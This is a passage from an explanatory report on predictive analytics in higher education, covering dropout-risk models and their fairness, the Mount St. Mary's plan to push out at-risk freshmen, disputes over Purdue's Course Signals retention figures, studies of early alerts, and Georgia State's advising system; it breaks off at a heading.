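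Changing the definition of success can change who seems to be treated unfairly, even if no score changes. Of every 100 domestic students in the test, about 66 succeeded and 34 did not. The replica flagged 19 of the 34 who did not succeed and 5 of the 66 who did, a false alarm rate of 8 percent. Suppose that 10 of the 34 had transferred to a university, and that the replica had flagged 6 of them. If the college counted transfers as successes, 76 students would have succeeded and 11 of them would have been flagged needlessly, a false alarm rate of 14 percent. If few international students transferred, their rate would stay near 2 percent and the gap between the groups would double.

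The researchers had no such breakdown, so they cannot tell how much of the international students' higher success rate comes from the model, from how the college selects them or from the support they get. The reasons students leave may also change. In February 2026 Ontario lifted a seven-year freeze on tuition and announced that it would shift student aid from grants toward loans, as CP24's *Ontario lifting post-secondary tuition freeze, boosting funding* (2026) reported. If this causes more students to leave for lack of money, the model will group them with students who failed their courses.

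Past help distorts the records too. The college has run early warning tools and support programs for years, but the researchers had no records of which students received help. If a student was close to leaving and an adviser persuaded her to stay, the data show only a success, and a model trained on her record will rate students like her as low risk.

### The students with no recorded gender

The hardest case is the smallest group, a single category in the college's data for students with non-binary identities, those who preferred not to answer, and those with no gender entered. This category had 154 of the 168,550 records and 42 of those in the test.

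The published rates imply that 18 of the 42 succeeded and 24 did not. The replica wrongly flagged 6 of the 18, a false alarm rate of 33 percent. One student more or less would move that rate by nearly 6 points, and the researchers' margin of error runs from 12 to 57 percent, but even the low end is above the rates for men and women. The replica missed only 7 of the 24 who did not succeed, a smaller share than among men or women. Whether these students were the best or worst served depends on whether flags bring useful help or stigma.

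No correction reliably changed these results. Separate recalibration had too few students to learn from and did not change the group's errors. For groups of fewer than 20, it defaulted to predicting that everyone would fail. The bias scores correctly predicted success for all 18 students who succeeded, but also predicted it for 16 of the 24 who did not.

It is also unclear whom these figures describe. Only 43 percent of the group succeeded, but some students may have no recorded gender because they left before anyone completed their file. The group is too small for the college to act on its figures separately, but merging it with a larger one would hide the errors in its scores. McConvey and colleagues recommend that colleges let students define their own categories, decide how the college may use the data and contest their classification. These changes would help, but the college would be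 asking gender-diverse students for more information about themselves while also scoring them.

The researchers could not measure errors by race or disability because the data included neither. They also could not measure errors by whether students were the first in their family to attend college, because the college had recorded this for only 47 percent of students. The replica still used this trait as an input.

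### What contracts, audits and in-house models could change

McConvey and colleagues conclude that colleges need power over the model itself. They want contracts that require vendors to disclose the data and features used in a model, share regular audits with student representatives, pay a penalty or offer another remedy when gaps grow too large, and allow retraining. They also note that many colleges lack the expertise to write such terms or judge a vendor's answers, and that a single college has little leverage because a few companies dominate the market. They add that a right to audit is of little use if the vendor does not cooperate.

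These obstacles are real, but they apply more to colleges that buy a finished product such as Navigate than to Centennial. The researchers say that purchasing puts the inputs, training data and definition of failure beyond a college's control. According to the earlier fieldwork, however, Centennial's data scientist chose the inputs, and the college used its own records as training data and its own definition of failure. The college could have counted transfers separately or dropped postal codes without asking DataRobot. The college's own data team also kept the accuracy figure to itself.

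The replica also supports building models in-house. A small team made it from the college's own records, and it ranked students well. The Virginia results suggest that a plain regression might do nearly as well. Staff who build their own model can see why it flagged a student and tell the adviser. They would still have to decide which kinds of error to accept, and corrections made during training had mixed results in the national survey.

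The main obstacle is staffing. Centennial had one data scientist, and the reasons for choosing DataRobot had already been lost through staff turnover. An in-house model that nobody can maintain could end up as opaque as a purchased one. Ontario's new funding could pay for more technical staff, but a college might do better to spend it on advisers. McConvey and colleagues cite research showing that when help is scarce, expanding it can do more good than improving predictions of who should get it.

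Some of the remedies require few resources. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar recommend that a college settle who approved a score, who may change the cut-off, who reviews the model's performance and who is responsible when it misclassifies a student. Centennial could have settled all four questions without seeing inside the model, but in 2023 its staff disagreed or did not know who was responsible for misclassifications.

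## Mount St. Mary's University: a plan to remove students judged at risk

In 2015 Simon Newman, the new president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, wanted to identify first-year students who were likely to drop out so that they would leave sooner. Newman had come to the small Catholic university from private equity. Writers on predictive analytics often cite the case, but it did not involve machine learning. The university gave its students a questionnaire, and no published account describes a model or formula that turned their answers into risk scores.

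### A survey for self-discovery

The student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, made the plan public on January 19, 2016, in *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate*, a report based on leaked emails. The president's office had developed a survey for new students to take at orientation on August 22, 2015. Greg Murry, the history professor who ran the seminar where they took it, told its instructors in July that the answers should help the university develop better measures for accepting students. But students read in the survey's introduction that it was "a very valuable tool that will help you discover more about yourself" and that there were no wrong answers. *Resource* (2016), a post on the blog How Did We Get Into This Mess?, reproduces more of the introduction, in which the university offered students insights into who they were and could become.

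The night before the survey, Provost David Rehm asked Newman how the university might use it. Newman replied, "My short term goal is to have 20-25 people leave by the 25th." He expected this to raise retention by 4 to 5 percent. On September 25, the university would count its students for the federal government. The retention rate is the share of first-time, first-year students who continue the next year (Student Press Law Center, 2016). Freshmen who left before the count would be excluded from the rate, so only later departures would lower it.

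Jaschik (2016) obtained a copy of the survey and described it for Inside Higher Ed in *The Questions Developed to Cull Students*. The survey began with harmless questions about possible new degree programs and whether success comes from hard work. Later, it asked students whether they had a learning disability and whether they were confident their family could pay for college. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Be Very Quiet. They're Culling Rabbits* (2016) quotes four of the mental health items, including "I felt depressed" and "I thought my life had been a failure". These items closely match the CES-D, a standard questionnaire for measuring symptoms of depression. Students also had to enter their six-digit identification numbers, so the university could link every answer to a name.

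Josh Hochschild, then a dean, wrote to colleagues that using the survey to choose students for dismissal would be unethical. Professors told Jaschik they had no objection to contacting students who were depressed or short of money, but they objected to doing so without telling students that their answers could help decide who would be discouraged from staying.

The plan also depended on this secrecy. A freshman who knew she could lose her place by admitting to depression would have had good reason to deny it, and the survey would then have failed to identify her. A college that forecasts from grades or course logins does not need students to answer candidly.

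### How the plan failed

On September 21 Newman asked Murry for a list of freshmen whom the seminar's instructors thought unlikely to complete the year successfully. Murry answered that they did not have enough information and might remove students who would succeed. By Murry's account, Newman replied that "there will be some collateral damage" and "You just have to drown the bunnies … put a Glock to their heads." An economics professor who was present confirmed this account. Newman later told the Associated Press that the words were insensitive and he had apologized.

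Three unnamed sources told The Mountain Echo that the president's office had the reporting date moved to October 2 to allow more time to collect names. The professors supplied none. "We simply ran out the clock," Murry said.

The best evidence indicates that the university dismissed nobody under the plan. Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, reported that the university never used the survey to identify students for removal, and later that it asked no students to leave. The free-speech group FIRE likewise wrote in *Mount St. Mary's University President Simon Newman Resigns* that Newman's proposal was never put into effect. The university did not answer when Jaschik asked whether anyone had tried to use the survey to identify students for removal. An adviser could have privately suggested that a student leave, but no report identifies such a student.

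The professors could stop the plan because Newman needed them to supply the names. A president whose university runs an early warning system already has a ranked list of students, which at some universities, such as Wisconsin–Milwaukee, includes those who have not yet started classes.

### Firings, a student vote and a resignation

The board of trustees learned of the article in December and investigated before the newspaper published it. Its chairman, John Coyne, wrote in *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees* that the program was meant to find and help struggling students within their first six weeks. He defended the refund and the conversation about whether to stay as consistent with the university's Catholic identity, and he blamed the article on a small group of faculty who wanted Newman gone. Inside Higher Ed noted that Coyne did not dispute the emails, which specified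 a number of students and a date.

On February 5, 2016, Newman announced that Rehm had resigned as provost at his request. Three days later he fired Ed Egan, the newspaper's faculty adviser, and Thane Naberhaus, a tenured philosophy professor who had criticized him. The letter firing Naberhaus, quoted in *Purge at the Mount* (Jaschik, 2016), accused him of violating a "duty of loyalty". Newman reinstated both men on February 12, but the faculty voted 87 to 3 that evening to ask Newman to resign, according to *The Latest* (Associated Press, 2016).

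The Associated Press (2016) reported that 719 students, or 76 percent of those voting in a student government poll, supported Newman's leadership. They made up about 45 percent of the nearly 1,600 students polled. According to The College Fix's *'Drown the bunnies' president overwhelmingly supported by students, hated by faculty* (2016), the poll asked whether students believed in the president's "leadership and vision for the future of the Mount". The question did not mention the retention plan, so the result is weak evidence that students approved of removing freshmen.

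Newman resigned on February 29, after the university's accreditor had asked for a report on matters including its integrity. FIRE argues that he would probably have survived the remark about bunnies if he had not fired his critics. If FIRE is right, his resignation shows that firing professors can force a president out, but it is much weaker evidence that the removal plan alone would have done so.

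### How many of the 25 would have stayed

Nobody seems to have checked whether the survey could predict who would drop out. To check, the university would have needed answers from earlier students whose outcomes it knew, and no report mentions any. Depression and money troubles make it harder to stay in college, so the answers might have had some predictive value. But a university would still have to decide how accurate a forecast must be to justify asking students to leave.

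About 500 students had committed to the class that entered in 2015, according to the Associated Press' *Fewer commit to college after firestorm over its president* (2016). Inside Higher Ed gives the university's retention rate as 78 percent. At that rate, 390 of the 500 would return for a second year and 110 would not. If the 25 removed students all came from the 110, the university would report 390 out of 475, or 82.1 percent. Newman's hoped-for gain therefore assumed that almost all of the removed students would have left anyway.

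For comparison, Business Insider's *Colleges Can Now Figure Out Which Students Will Be Successful* describes a model that could forecast students' results with 75 percent accuracy two weeks into a course. If a forecast were right about 75 percent of the students who would leave and 75 percent of those who would return, it would correctly flag about 82 students who would leave and wrongly flag about 98 who would return, so more than half of the flags would be false alarms. The table shows what would happen if the university removed 25 of the flagged students.

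| Share of students the forecast gets right | Of the 25 removed, would have returned | Reported retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (names drawn at random) | 19 or 20 | 78.0% |
| 75% | 13 or 14 | 79.3% |
| 90% | 7 | 80.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 82.1% |

A university that removed only the 25 students with the worst scores could do better than the middle rows if its scores ranked students well. But even the 90 percent forecast, which is far better than a new questionnaire is likely to be, would lead the university to remove seven students who were going to reach their second year.

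In *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment*, Scott (2016) interviewed a student who could have been among those judged at risk. Grace Wagler had been homeschooled, and after she arrived she called her mother in tears every day. She never took the survey, but she said that if someone had told her as a freshman to go, "I would have gone." A faculty adviser helped her, and by 2016 she was a junior. If she had left when asked, the university would have recorded her departure as a correct prediction, because no one could have shown that she would otherwise have stayed.

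### Newman's case for an early exit

Newman published his defense, *College Retention*, three days after the story broke. He points out that only 59 percent of students who start at a four-year institution earn a bachelor's degree there within six years, while a year at a private four-year institution costs an average of $43,921 with room and board. More than 20 percent of first-year students who drop out still owe loans. He proposes that colleges look for warning signs, offer mentoring or counseling first, and refund the tuition of students who do not respond and do not want to be there.

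The argument has some merit, because a college that keeps charging a student it expects to fail is profiting from her, and a full refund would cost the university money. Raising admission standards would be another honest way to avoid enrolling students who are likely to fail, and Newman's faculty critics said they would accept that.

But a refund in November spares a student as much debt as one in September, and by then she would have midterm grades. The university's only reason to prefer September is its retention rate. Newman's leading warning sign was a continuing grade point average below 2.0, which a freshman cannot have five weeks after orientation. Michelle Asha Cooper, president of the Institute for Higher Education Policy, told the Associated Press that even six weeks is too short to judge a student's chances. A college that wanted to spare students debt could offer every freshman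 the same refund and let them decide, without a forecast or a secret survey.

### Why a retention target rewards removal

A college can raise its retention rate by keeping more students or by counting fewer of them. In the class of 500, persuading 21 of the 110 likely leavers to stay would raise the rate to 82.2 percent and leave the college with 411 second-year students. Removing 25 of the likely leavers before the count would raise it to 82.1 percent, with only 390 second-year students. The improvement would look practically the same in a ranking.

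The results are worse in the middle rows of the table. With the 75 percent forecast, the university has about 376 returning students instead of 390, yet it reports a higher retention rate. Removing the listed students raises the rate whenever they are less likely to return than the others, even if most of the listed students would have returned.

A college loses tuition when it removes students, but a president may still prefer removal because its effect on the retention rate is quick and fairly certain, while tutoring may not work.

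Palmer and Ezeugo (2018), in *Five Ways to Turn Data-Informed Student Nudging from Bad to Good*, contrast Mount St. Mary's with Lone Star College–Montgomery in Texas. Using software from the vendor Civitas Learning, Lone Star found that part-time students who switched to full-time schedules were much more likely to stay enrolled. It then steered new students toward orientation, advising and success courses, and the number of first-time students taking more than 12 credits rose by 31 percent. Lone Star clearly treated its students better, but the evidence that it helped them is weak. Students who can switch to full-time study probably have more money and time than those who can't, and extra credits usually bring the college more tuition.

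### Other uses of forecasts to exclude students

Mount St. Mary's is the only well-documented case known of a university planning to remove enrolled students because they were predicted to drop out. Much of the literature describes potential harms. Ekowo and Palmer (2016) warn in *The Promise and Peril of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* that profiling could discourage capable students, a concern critics also raised about advisers seeing Navigate's scores for different majors. New America (2017), which published their paper, adds that a college could use forecasts to justify spending less on recruiting low-income students because they are less certain to enroll.

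Colleges already use predictive models to decide which students to recruit. Rubel and Jones (2017), in *Data Analytics in Higher Education*, report that Wichita State University's model identified likely enrollees with 96 percent success, compared with 82 percent for its consultants. An applicant who never gets a letter has no way to know why. Such models could plausibly exclude students, but Rubel and Jones do not document anyone excluded this way.

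Cooper said she had never heard of another full-tuition refund, but a for-profit university had already tried something similar. Kaplan described a program, begun in 2010, that let all first-time undergraduates at Kaplan University take real classes for five weeks without owing tuition. Their admission was conditional during that time, but Kaplan did not use a secret forecast to single out students.

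The closest parallel is in nursing schools, which accreditors judge partly by how many graduates pass the national licensing exam. Veterans Education Success (2023), an advocacy group, told federal advisers on accreditation that schools can inflate this pass rate by holding back students who have met every academic requirement but scored too low on a practice or exit exam. According to Republic Report (2017), the National League for Nursing objected in 2012 to schools using standardized tests to block students from graduating or taking the licensing exam.

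Unlike Newman's survey, these exit exams have a long research record as predictors of the licensing result. Nursing schools also argue that they have a duty to protect the public, but the licensing exam already does that, so holding a student back from it mainly protects the school's pass rate. A student wrongly held back may have paid for the whole program by then, and would lose far more than one who left early with a refund.

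Other colleges could have quietly done what Newman tried to do, because the usual statistics would not reveal it. Dallas College's *Lost Not Forgotten* (2025) notes that much research on community college students covers only those still enrolled on the census date, when colleges make their official count, and that far less is known about those who leave earlier. If colleges also published how many students attended in the first week, outsiders could at least see how many left before the count.

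## What a warning does to the student who receives it: Purdue, CUNY and Oklahoma State

Newman wanted to use forecasts to get students to leave. Most colleges only send the student a warning, or ask an adviser to call, hoping she will get help. But a warning also tells her that her college thinks she may fail, and she may believe it. Studies from Purdue University, the City University of New York (CUNY) and Oklahoma State University reach different conclusions about the effects of such warnings. None of them assigned the warnings at random, so each result depends partly on who took the courses that used warnings, whom the teachers flagged or which teachers chose to use the system.

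### Purdue's traffic lights

By 2007 Purdue, a public university in Indiana, was trying out Course Signals, software that showed each student in a course a red, yellow or green light. eCampus News (2013) reported that red meant a high likelihood of failing and yellow a potential problem. Ellucian, a software company, later sold the system to other colleges, and many competitors copied its basic design.

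e-Literate's *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems*, a post on an education technology blog, explains how the model worked. It relied mainly on four things it could see on the course website: how often a student logged in, whether she turned in assignments, her grades, and whether she took part in discussions. It compared each with the class average, because instructors use the website in different ways. It then adjusted for her background, including earlier grades, admission test scores and demographic data. An honors student living on campus could go a week without logging in and raise less concern than a student on academic probation who lived elsewhere. As with Navigate, two students who behaved the same way could get different ratings.

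Instructors decided when to run the model and sent students messages suggesting what to change. The emails became more insistent over time and urged students to visit the tutoring center, where staff kept track of who came. Purdue's researchers believed that many struggling first-year students don't know when or how to ask for help, and that repeated warnings could teach them.

### Better grades, with some students withdrawing

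Three Purdue researchers, Matthew Pistilli, Kimberly Arnold and Matthew Bethune, described the results in EDUCAUSE Review in July 2012. They compared grades in three courses with grades from an earlier year, when the same professor taught each course without Signals. In psychology, which had more than 2,200 students each time, the share earning an A or B rose from 56 to 65 percent, and the share earning a D or F fell from 19 to 14 percent. In statistics, the share earning an A or B rose from 30 to 57 percent. Emails alone are unlikely to have caused an increase that large, and the statistics class had also shrunk from 486 students to 297.

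The researchers also found that students in Signals courses sought help earlier and more often. These course-level results have held up better than anything else Purdue published about Signals, and critics of its retention figures mostly did not challenge them. But one of those critics, Michael Caulfield, had already given a reason to doubt any comparison of Purdue classes across years. In *Course Signals and Analytics* (2012), he pointed out that retention among students who had never taken a Signals course rose from 73 percent for those who entered in 2007 to 82 percent for those who entered in 2009. Something other than the warnings was helping Purdue's students stay enrolled, and it may have raised their grades too.

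Pistilli told NPR that some students withdrew earlier after seeing their progress, according to EdTech Magazine's *Signals Is an Analytical Crystal Ball for Students* (2014). In psychology, withdrawals rose from 1.8 to 2.9 percent, though in statistics they fell from 5.1 to 1.7 percent. The extra withdrawals in psychology could explain at most a fifth of the drop in Ds and Fs, so the better grades there did not come mainly from weak students leaving. Still, a red light could lead a student to withdraw from a course she was going to fail or scare her out of one she would have passed, and Purdue's figures count both as withdrawals.

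### Why staying longer looked like a benefit

Purdue made a larger claim about retention, reporting that it retained 87 percent of students over four years if they had taken at least one Signals course, compared with 69 percent of those who had taken none. Purdue also claimed in a September 2013 press release that taking two such courses raised the six-year graduation rate by 21.48 percent, as Straumsheim (2013) reported in *Student retention software comes under microscope*. Pistilli called two courses "the magic number".

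Caulfield, who ran online and blended learning at Washington State University's Vancouver campus, looked into the figures because a college where he had worked was considering buying the software. He argued that Purdue had reversed cause and effect. Students who stay longer take more courses, and so have more chances to take one that uses Signals. In *A Simple, Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue* (2013), he compared this to counting car accidents. People who have had many accidents live longer on average than people who have had few, because each extra year of life is another chance to have one.

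A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a quarter of courses use Signals, that students end up in them by chance, and that the warnings do nothing. Of 1,000 freshmen, 130 leave after one term, having taken four courses, and 870 stay for the year and take ten. (Between 13 and 14 percent of the Purdue students in the 2012 figures had left after a year.) A student who takes four courses has a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of never taking one that uses Signals, compared with 6 percent (0.75¹⁰) for a student who takes ten.

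| Signals courses taken | Leave after one term | Stay | Share who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 49 | 54% |
| One | 55 | 163 | 75% |
| Two or more | 34 | 658 | 95% |

A university that interpreted this table the way Purdue interpreted its own would conclude that taking two courses with useless warnings raises retention by 41 percentage points.

The assumptions that a quarter of courses used Signals and that students took four or ten courses come from Caulfield's post *Why the Course Signals Math Does Not Add Up* (2013). (He gave the departing student a 16 percent chance of two Signals courses, but the right figure is 26 percent for two or more.) For Purdue's pilot years he guessed that only 5 percent of courses used Signals. On that assumption, 83 percent of students with no Signals courses would stay, compared with 92 percent of those with one and 98 percent of those with two or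 more. Purdue reported one-year retention of 83, 97 and 98 percent. So even if the warnings had no effect, Purdue could have seen roughly two thirds of the gain for students with one Signals course, and practically all of it for the much smaller group with two or more.

Alfred Essa, then head of research and development at the publisher McGraw-Hill Education, turned the argument into a simulation. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* quotes his results. He replaced "took a class using Course Signals" with "were given a chocolate" and found that students who got two or more chocolates had higher retention, because they had been enrolled longer to receive them.

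### What the objection leaves unexplained

Caulfield thought his model also explained a change in Purdue's data. Among students who entered in 2007, those who had taken one Signals course did almost as well as those who had taken two or more. Among 2009 entrants, when many more courses used the system, students with one Signals course were slightly less likely to stay than students with none. Caulfield wrote that the model predicted this, since by then the typical dropout would also have taken one Signals course.

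The arithmetic does not support his claim. In the model, a student who takes *n* courses is *n* × *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to have exactly one Signals course as to have none, where *p* is the share of courses that use Signals. If students who stay take ten courses and those who leave take four, the odds of staying are 10/4, or 2.5, times as high for students with one Signals course as for those with none, however widely the system spreads.

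Purdue's own account contains a better explanation. Signals ran mostly in large introductory courses, which students with strong high school records often test out of. As more of these courses adopted Signals, well-prepared students probably made up a growing share of those who had never taken a Signals course. Pistilli and his colleagues used this to explain why students with two or more Signals courses had the lowest four-year graduation rate, 39 percent, compared with 41 percent for students with none. They expected that group to overtake the others by its fifth year. But if preparation determines who takes Signals courses, the retention figures do not show the effect of Signals either.

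The warnings may still have improved retention. Caulfield wrote in 2012 that he would bet they had, and in *Purdue Course Signals Data Issue Explainer* (2013) he added that the effect was probably well below the 21 percent Purdue claimed. As a simple check, he suggested leaving out first-term dropouts and comparing only students with full course loads. Pistilli told Straumsheim that Purdue had done "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates". When Essa asked Purdue to share its data, Pistilli said he was open to discussing it but that open access could violate students' privacy.

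The study's peer reviewers had also missed the problem. Caulfield first wrote in his explainer that the study had never been peer reviewed outside a conference, then added a correction because that conference fully reviews its papers. According to e-Literate, a Purdue spokesman was still promoting the graduation figure two years after it was challenged, when none of the project's researchers still worked there.

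### Flagged students at a community college

The error at Purdue made the warnings look more effective, whereas comparing flagged students with unflagged ones usually makes warnings look less effective than they are. In the CUNY doctoral dissertation *When College is Not Working Out*, Lackner (2025) analyzed two large sets of student records from an open-access public community college, along with a survey of students. Students with early alert flags were among those at highest risk of dropping out, as were part-time students and those with little support from family and friends.

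*Early Alerts and Unintended Consequences*, an article in Phil Hill's education technology newsletter, On EdTech, quotes the details of Lackner's analysis. Flagged students did worse on every outcome, even after Lackner adjusted for the available data on their backgrounds, their time in college and the help they received. Those who got a flag but no help did worst. Similar students who got a flag followed by tutoring or "Kudos" were more likely to stay. Lackner concluded that a flag is partly "a signal to students that college is not for them", and recommended that colleges move away from flagging toward academic support, campus jobs and financial incentives to see advisers and tutors. The article went further and suggested that early alerts might be a slightly kinder version of the remark by the university president who wanted to push students out early.

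But teachers base flags on what they notice, including things that student records leave out. Suppose 1,000 students have identical records, but 200 of them have trouble that the college has not recorded, such as a sick parent. Half of these 200 will drop out, compared with a fifth of the other 800. Teachers notice missed classes and flag 120 of the 200, along with 40 of the 800. If the flags have no effect, 68 of the 160 flagged students will drop out, or 42.5 percent, compared with 23 percent of those without a flag. Adjusting for the recorded data cannot close that gap, because the students' records are identical.

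A flag can look harmful even when it helps. If the teachers' flags kept 16 of the 160 students from dropping out, 32.5 percent would still drop out, well above 23 percent.

The finding about students who got no help fits both Lackner's explanation and the rival one. A warning that comes without help should discourage a student most, as Lackner's explanation implies. But students who go to tutoring after a flag are those who still want to pass and can spare the time, while those who never respond may have already stopped coming. Kudos are an even weaker test if they are messages of praise, as the name suggests, because a student usually has to do something well to get them. Lackner also found that students who had left college tended to report money struggles and a lack of people to turn to, problems a teacher may notice before they appear in the college's records.

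The rival explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, though the data can't show how much. *Evaluating the Short-Term Causal Effect of Early Alert on Student Performance* (2024) faced the same problem at a public state university. It used several years of midterm and final grades and several methods for estimating effects without an experiment, which suggested that alerts lowered students' grades. But after sensitivity analyses, which test whether a factor missing from the data could explain such a result, the study concluded that the alerts did not improve performance in the short run and probably had a negligible effect. Simpson (2014), in *Early alert in community college*, found no significant difference overall between students who received alerts in developmental courses and those who did not.

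### Teachers who choose to send alerts

The Oklahoma State study avoids this problem by comparing whole classes, including students who were not flagged, so it does not matter that teachers flag students who are already in trouble. According to On EdTech, the study covered 6,716 students in 18 lower-level courses, including economics, statistics and accounting. Each course had at least one instructor who used academic alerts and at least one who did not, with 50 or more students in each group. Comparing instructors within the same course keeps differences in difficulty between courses from being mistaken for an effect of alerts. Students whose instructors used alerts withdrew less often, earned higher average grades and were more likely to get a C or better.

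But instructors chose whether to use alerts. An instructor who takes the time to write them may also answer email faster, explain assignments better or grade more generously, and her students would have done well without the alerts. Grading is a particular worry because the instructors who sent the alerts presumably also gave the grades. Bird and colleagues found instructors' past grading useful enough to include as an input to their course model for Virginia's community colleges. Students may also have picked the more attentive teachers.

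The number of students makes the result look firmer than it is. If each course had only two instructors, the study compared 36 teachers, and a few unusually good or generous ones could move the averages. On EdTech calls the findings solid, citing the researchers' sensitivity analyses. Those analyses can show how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result, but they cannot rule out that teachers differed that much. Purdue's data raise the same doubt. Instructors in its successful Signals courses sent warnings about five or six times a term, compared with an average of 2.3 for all courses. Frequent warnings may improve a course, or the most committed teachers may send more of them.

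Purdue compared the same professor in different years, and Oklahoma State compared different teachers of the same course. A college could get a better estimate by combining the two methods. Suppose the pass rate rises in one year from 74 to 80 percent with teachers who have just started to use alerts, and from 70 to 74 percent with the other teachers. Purdue's method would compare 80 with 74 and attribute 6 points to the alerts. Oklahoma State's would also find 6 points, by comparing the two groups in the second year. But pass rates rose by 4 points without alerts, so the combined method would attribute only 2 points to them. It would still assume that the two groups would otherwise have improved equally. A trial with random assignment, such as the one at Georgia State and ten other universities, does not need that assumption.

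### What students say about being flagged

Surveys can test part of Lackner's explanation, because students can report whether a warning made them want to leave. *Awareness to Action* (2025) surveyed 356 undergraduates at Arizona State University, where instructors send students negative or positive alerts. Students get an email and a text message telling them to check their university web page for the alert. Of the 110 students who had received an alert and answered questions about it, 44 percent said they felt bad, 23 percent felt indifferent and 12 percent felt good. Many worried about their grades, but 44 percent also worried about their permanent record, 42 percent about what the instructor thought of them and 39 percent about their parents finding out.

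These figures probably understate how unpleasant a negative alert is, because 40 of the 110 students had received only positive ones. If everyone who felt bad was among the 70 who had received a negative alert, more than two thirds of that group felt bad.

Feeling bad about an alert did not usually lead students to give up. In the *Awareness to Action* survey, 64 percent said they had changed their behavior, most often by studying differently or coming to class more. On average, respondents disagreed both that the alert had made them feel pressure to drop the course and that a student who gets a negative alert should withdraw. This is some evidence against the idea that students take a flag to mean they don't belong, but it comes from students who were still enrolled. The survey ran in spring 2024 and most respondents were in their first year, so it missed any freshman who got a warning in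 the fall and left for good. Nineteen percent had dropped or withdrawn from the course the alert was about. *Awareness to Action* interprets this as a sign that most students were motivated to persist, but the figure means little without the rate for students with similar grades who got no alert.

*Awareness to Action* reports that an earlier survey, in Velasco's *Early Alert Programs* (2020), had less encouraging results. Students most often responded to an alert by doing nothing. Some were happy that someone had cared enough to reach out, while others felt indifferent or afraid. Asked whom they wanted to talk to afterward, 76 percent named their instructor and only 33 percent an adviser, though many early warning systems send the flag to an adviser.

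New America's *The Importance of Including Student Voices within Early Alert Systems* (2021) describes a student named Patrick, who also wanted any warning to come from his instructor. Patrick, the first in his family to attend college, was having trouble with microeconomics and asked his professor for help after class. The professor gave him no reason to worry. A few days later he began getting repeated emails and texts telling him that he was failing and should see his academic adviser, and he felt betrayed and confused. He had already asked for help, which Purdue's warnings were supposed to teach students to do. One student's account can't show how common this is, but it does show how an automated message can undercut a teacher.

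The wording of a warning also matters. Community college leaders interviewed by New America gave the example of a message that used the word "probation" about students' academic standing and finances, according to Higher Ed Dive. Students took it badly, which probably made them less willing to accept help. At many of these colleges, one or two people managed all the alerts on top of other duties, and some flagged students never heard from anyone. If Lackner is right that a flag without help does the most harm, understaffing like this could lead to that harm.

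### Emails written to encourage

*Learning Analytics for Early Identification of At-Risk Students and Feedback Intervention* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study from Monash University in Australia in which researchers tried to write warnings that students would welcome. They trained a model on one semester's students in an undergraduate course and used it to find at-risk students in the next. The model ranked the new students well, with an AUC above 0.8. Feedback experts then wrote emails meant to strengthen the relationship between student and instructor, and the researchers sent them to the at-risk students twice during the semester.

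More than 30 percent of these students opened learning activities they had not used before within two weeks of an email. Some would have done so anyway, since students move on to new material every week and many catch up before an exam. The students who answered a survey were generally satisfied with the emails, and 60 percent of them wanted more. But only 9 percent of the at-risk students answered, and those who were upset by the email or had stopped reading messages from the university would be among the least likely to reply. Sending the emails to a random half of the at-risk students would have shown how many opened the activities because of them.

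## Georgia State and ten other universities: a trial of advising with risk alerts

Colleges can test whether contacting students helps those students by choosing at random whom to contact. Eleven American universities did this with more than 10,000 students, in a trial modeled on the advising system at Georgia State University in Atlanta. By 2020, more than 500 colleges had sent staff to see how Georgia State had raised its graduation rate, according to Georgia State University (2020).

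### Alerts and advisers at Georgia State

Georgia State began using its GPS Advising system in August 2012, after developing it with EAB, the company behind Navigate. Georgia State University (2014) describes more than 700 alerts, each triggered when a student does something that past records link to not graduating. For example, the records showed that a nursing student needed at least a B+ in her first math course to be on track for a degree, although the program accepted a C. Advisers get their alerts each morning and aim to contact the students within 24 hours.

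An adviser learns more from an alert of this kind than from a risk score. WTOP's *Colleges Raise Graduation Rates With New Statistical Tools* (2016) quotes a French major whose adviser emailed him that a course he had registered for would count only as an elective. The adviser recommended a required course instead, and the student stayed on schedule. But like Navigate's Major Explorer, the system also estimates a student's chance of succeeding in every major, which raises the same worry about steering.

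Georgia State added 42 advisers when it introduced the alerts, which brought the caseload down to about 300 students each. Accounts of the earlier caseload range from just over 700 to 1,500. Alerts prompted 43,000 meetings between advisers and students in 2013–14 and more than 100,000 in 2019–20. Georgia State reports that 90 percent of the upfront cost went to staff rather than technology. The University Innovation Alliance's *Data to Action in Higher Ed* quotes Allison Calhoun-Brown, Georgia State's head of student success, as saying of predictive analytics, "that alone isn't the magic".

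### What the rising graduation rate cannot show

The table shows the share of Georgia State's bachelor's students who graduated there within six years. It combines the university's own figures with those in EAB's *Georgia State Case Study* (2019), Ithaka S+R's *Building a Pathway to Student Success at Georgia State University* and the University System of Georgia's *Six-Year Baccalaureate Graduation Rates*.

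| 2003 | 2008 | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 43% | 48% | 51% | 54% | 55% | 53% | 56% |

The students counted in the 2012 graduation rate had nearly finished their six years when the alerts began that August. So the rate rose 19 points in the nine years before the alerts and about 5 points in the ten years after. WTOP reported a six-point rise since Georgia State introduced the system, but it seems to have counted from 2011, and half of that rise came before advisers saw any alerts.

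The slower rise does not show that the alerts failed, because no one can tell from these figures what the rate would have been without them. Georgia State may have made its easiest gains first, and the pandemic interrupted the later years. The university was also enrolling more low-income students, and the share of students receiving federal Pell Grants rose from 31 percent in 2003 to 58 percent in 2013.

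The university was also making other changes. Since 1999 it had grouped freshmen into classes that studied together. It started peer tutoring in 2005 and redesigned introductory math in 2006, after which the share of students failing or dropping those courses fell from 43 to 19 percent. In 2011 it began giving small grants to students who were about to lose their places over unpaid fees, and in 2012 it opened a summer program for its weakest entrants. Ithaka S+R, the nonprofit research group behind the case study, concluded that no single initiative was responsible for the improvement. The cause may lie outside the university, since The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that completion across all of Georgia's colleges once rose 9.3 points in five years.

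Universities that follow Georgia State's approach also tend to cite before-and-after gains as evidence. Leaders of Southern Illinois University Carbondale visited Georgia State in 2023, and *SIU strengthens student success collaboration with Georgia State* (SIU News, 2026) reported that first-year retention had risen 7.1 points in a year, to 73.9 percent. The increase may have come from better advising or from a better-prepared class.

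### The trial

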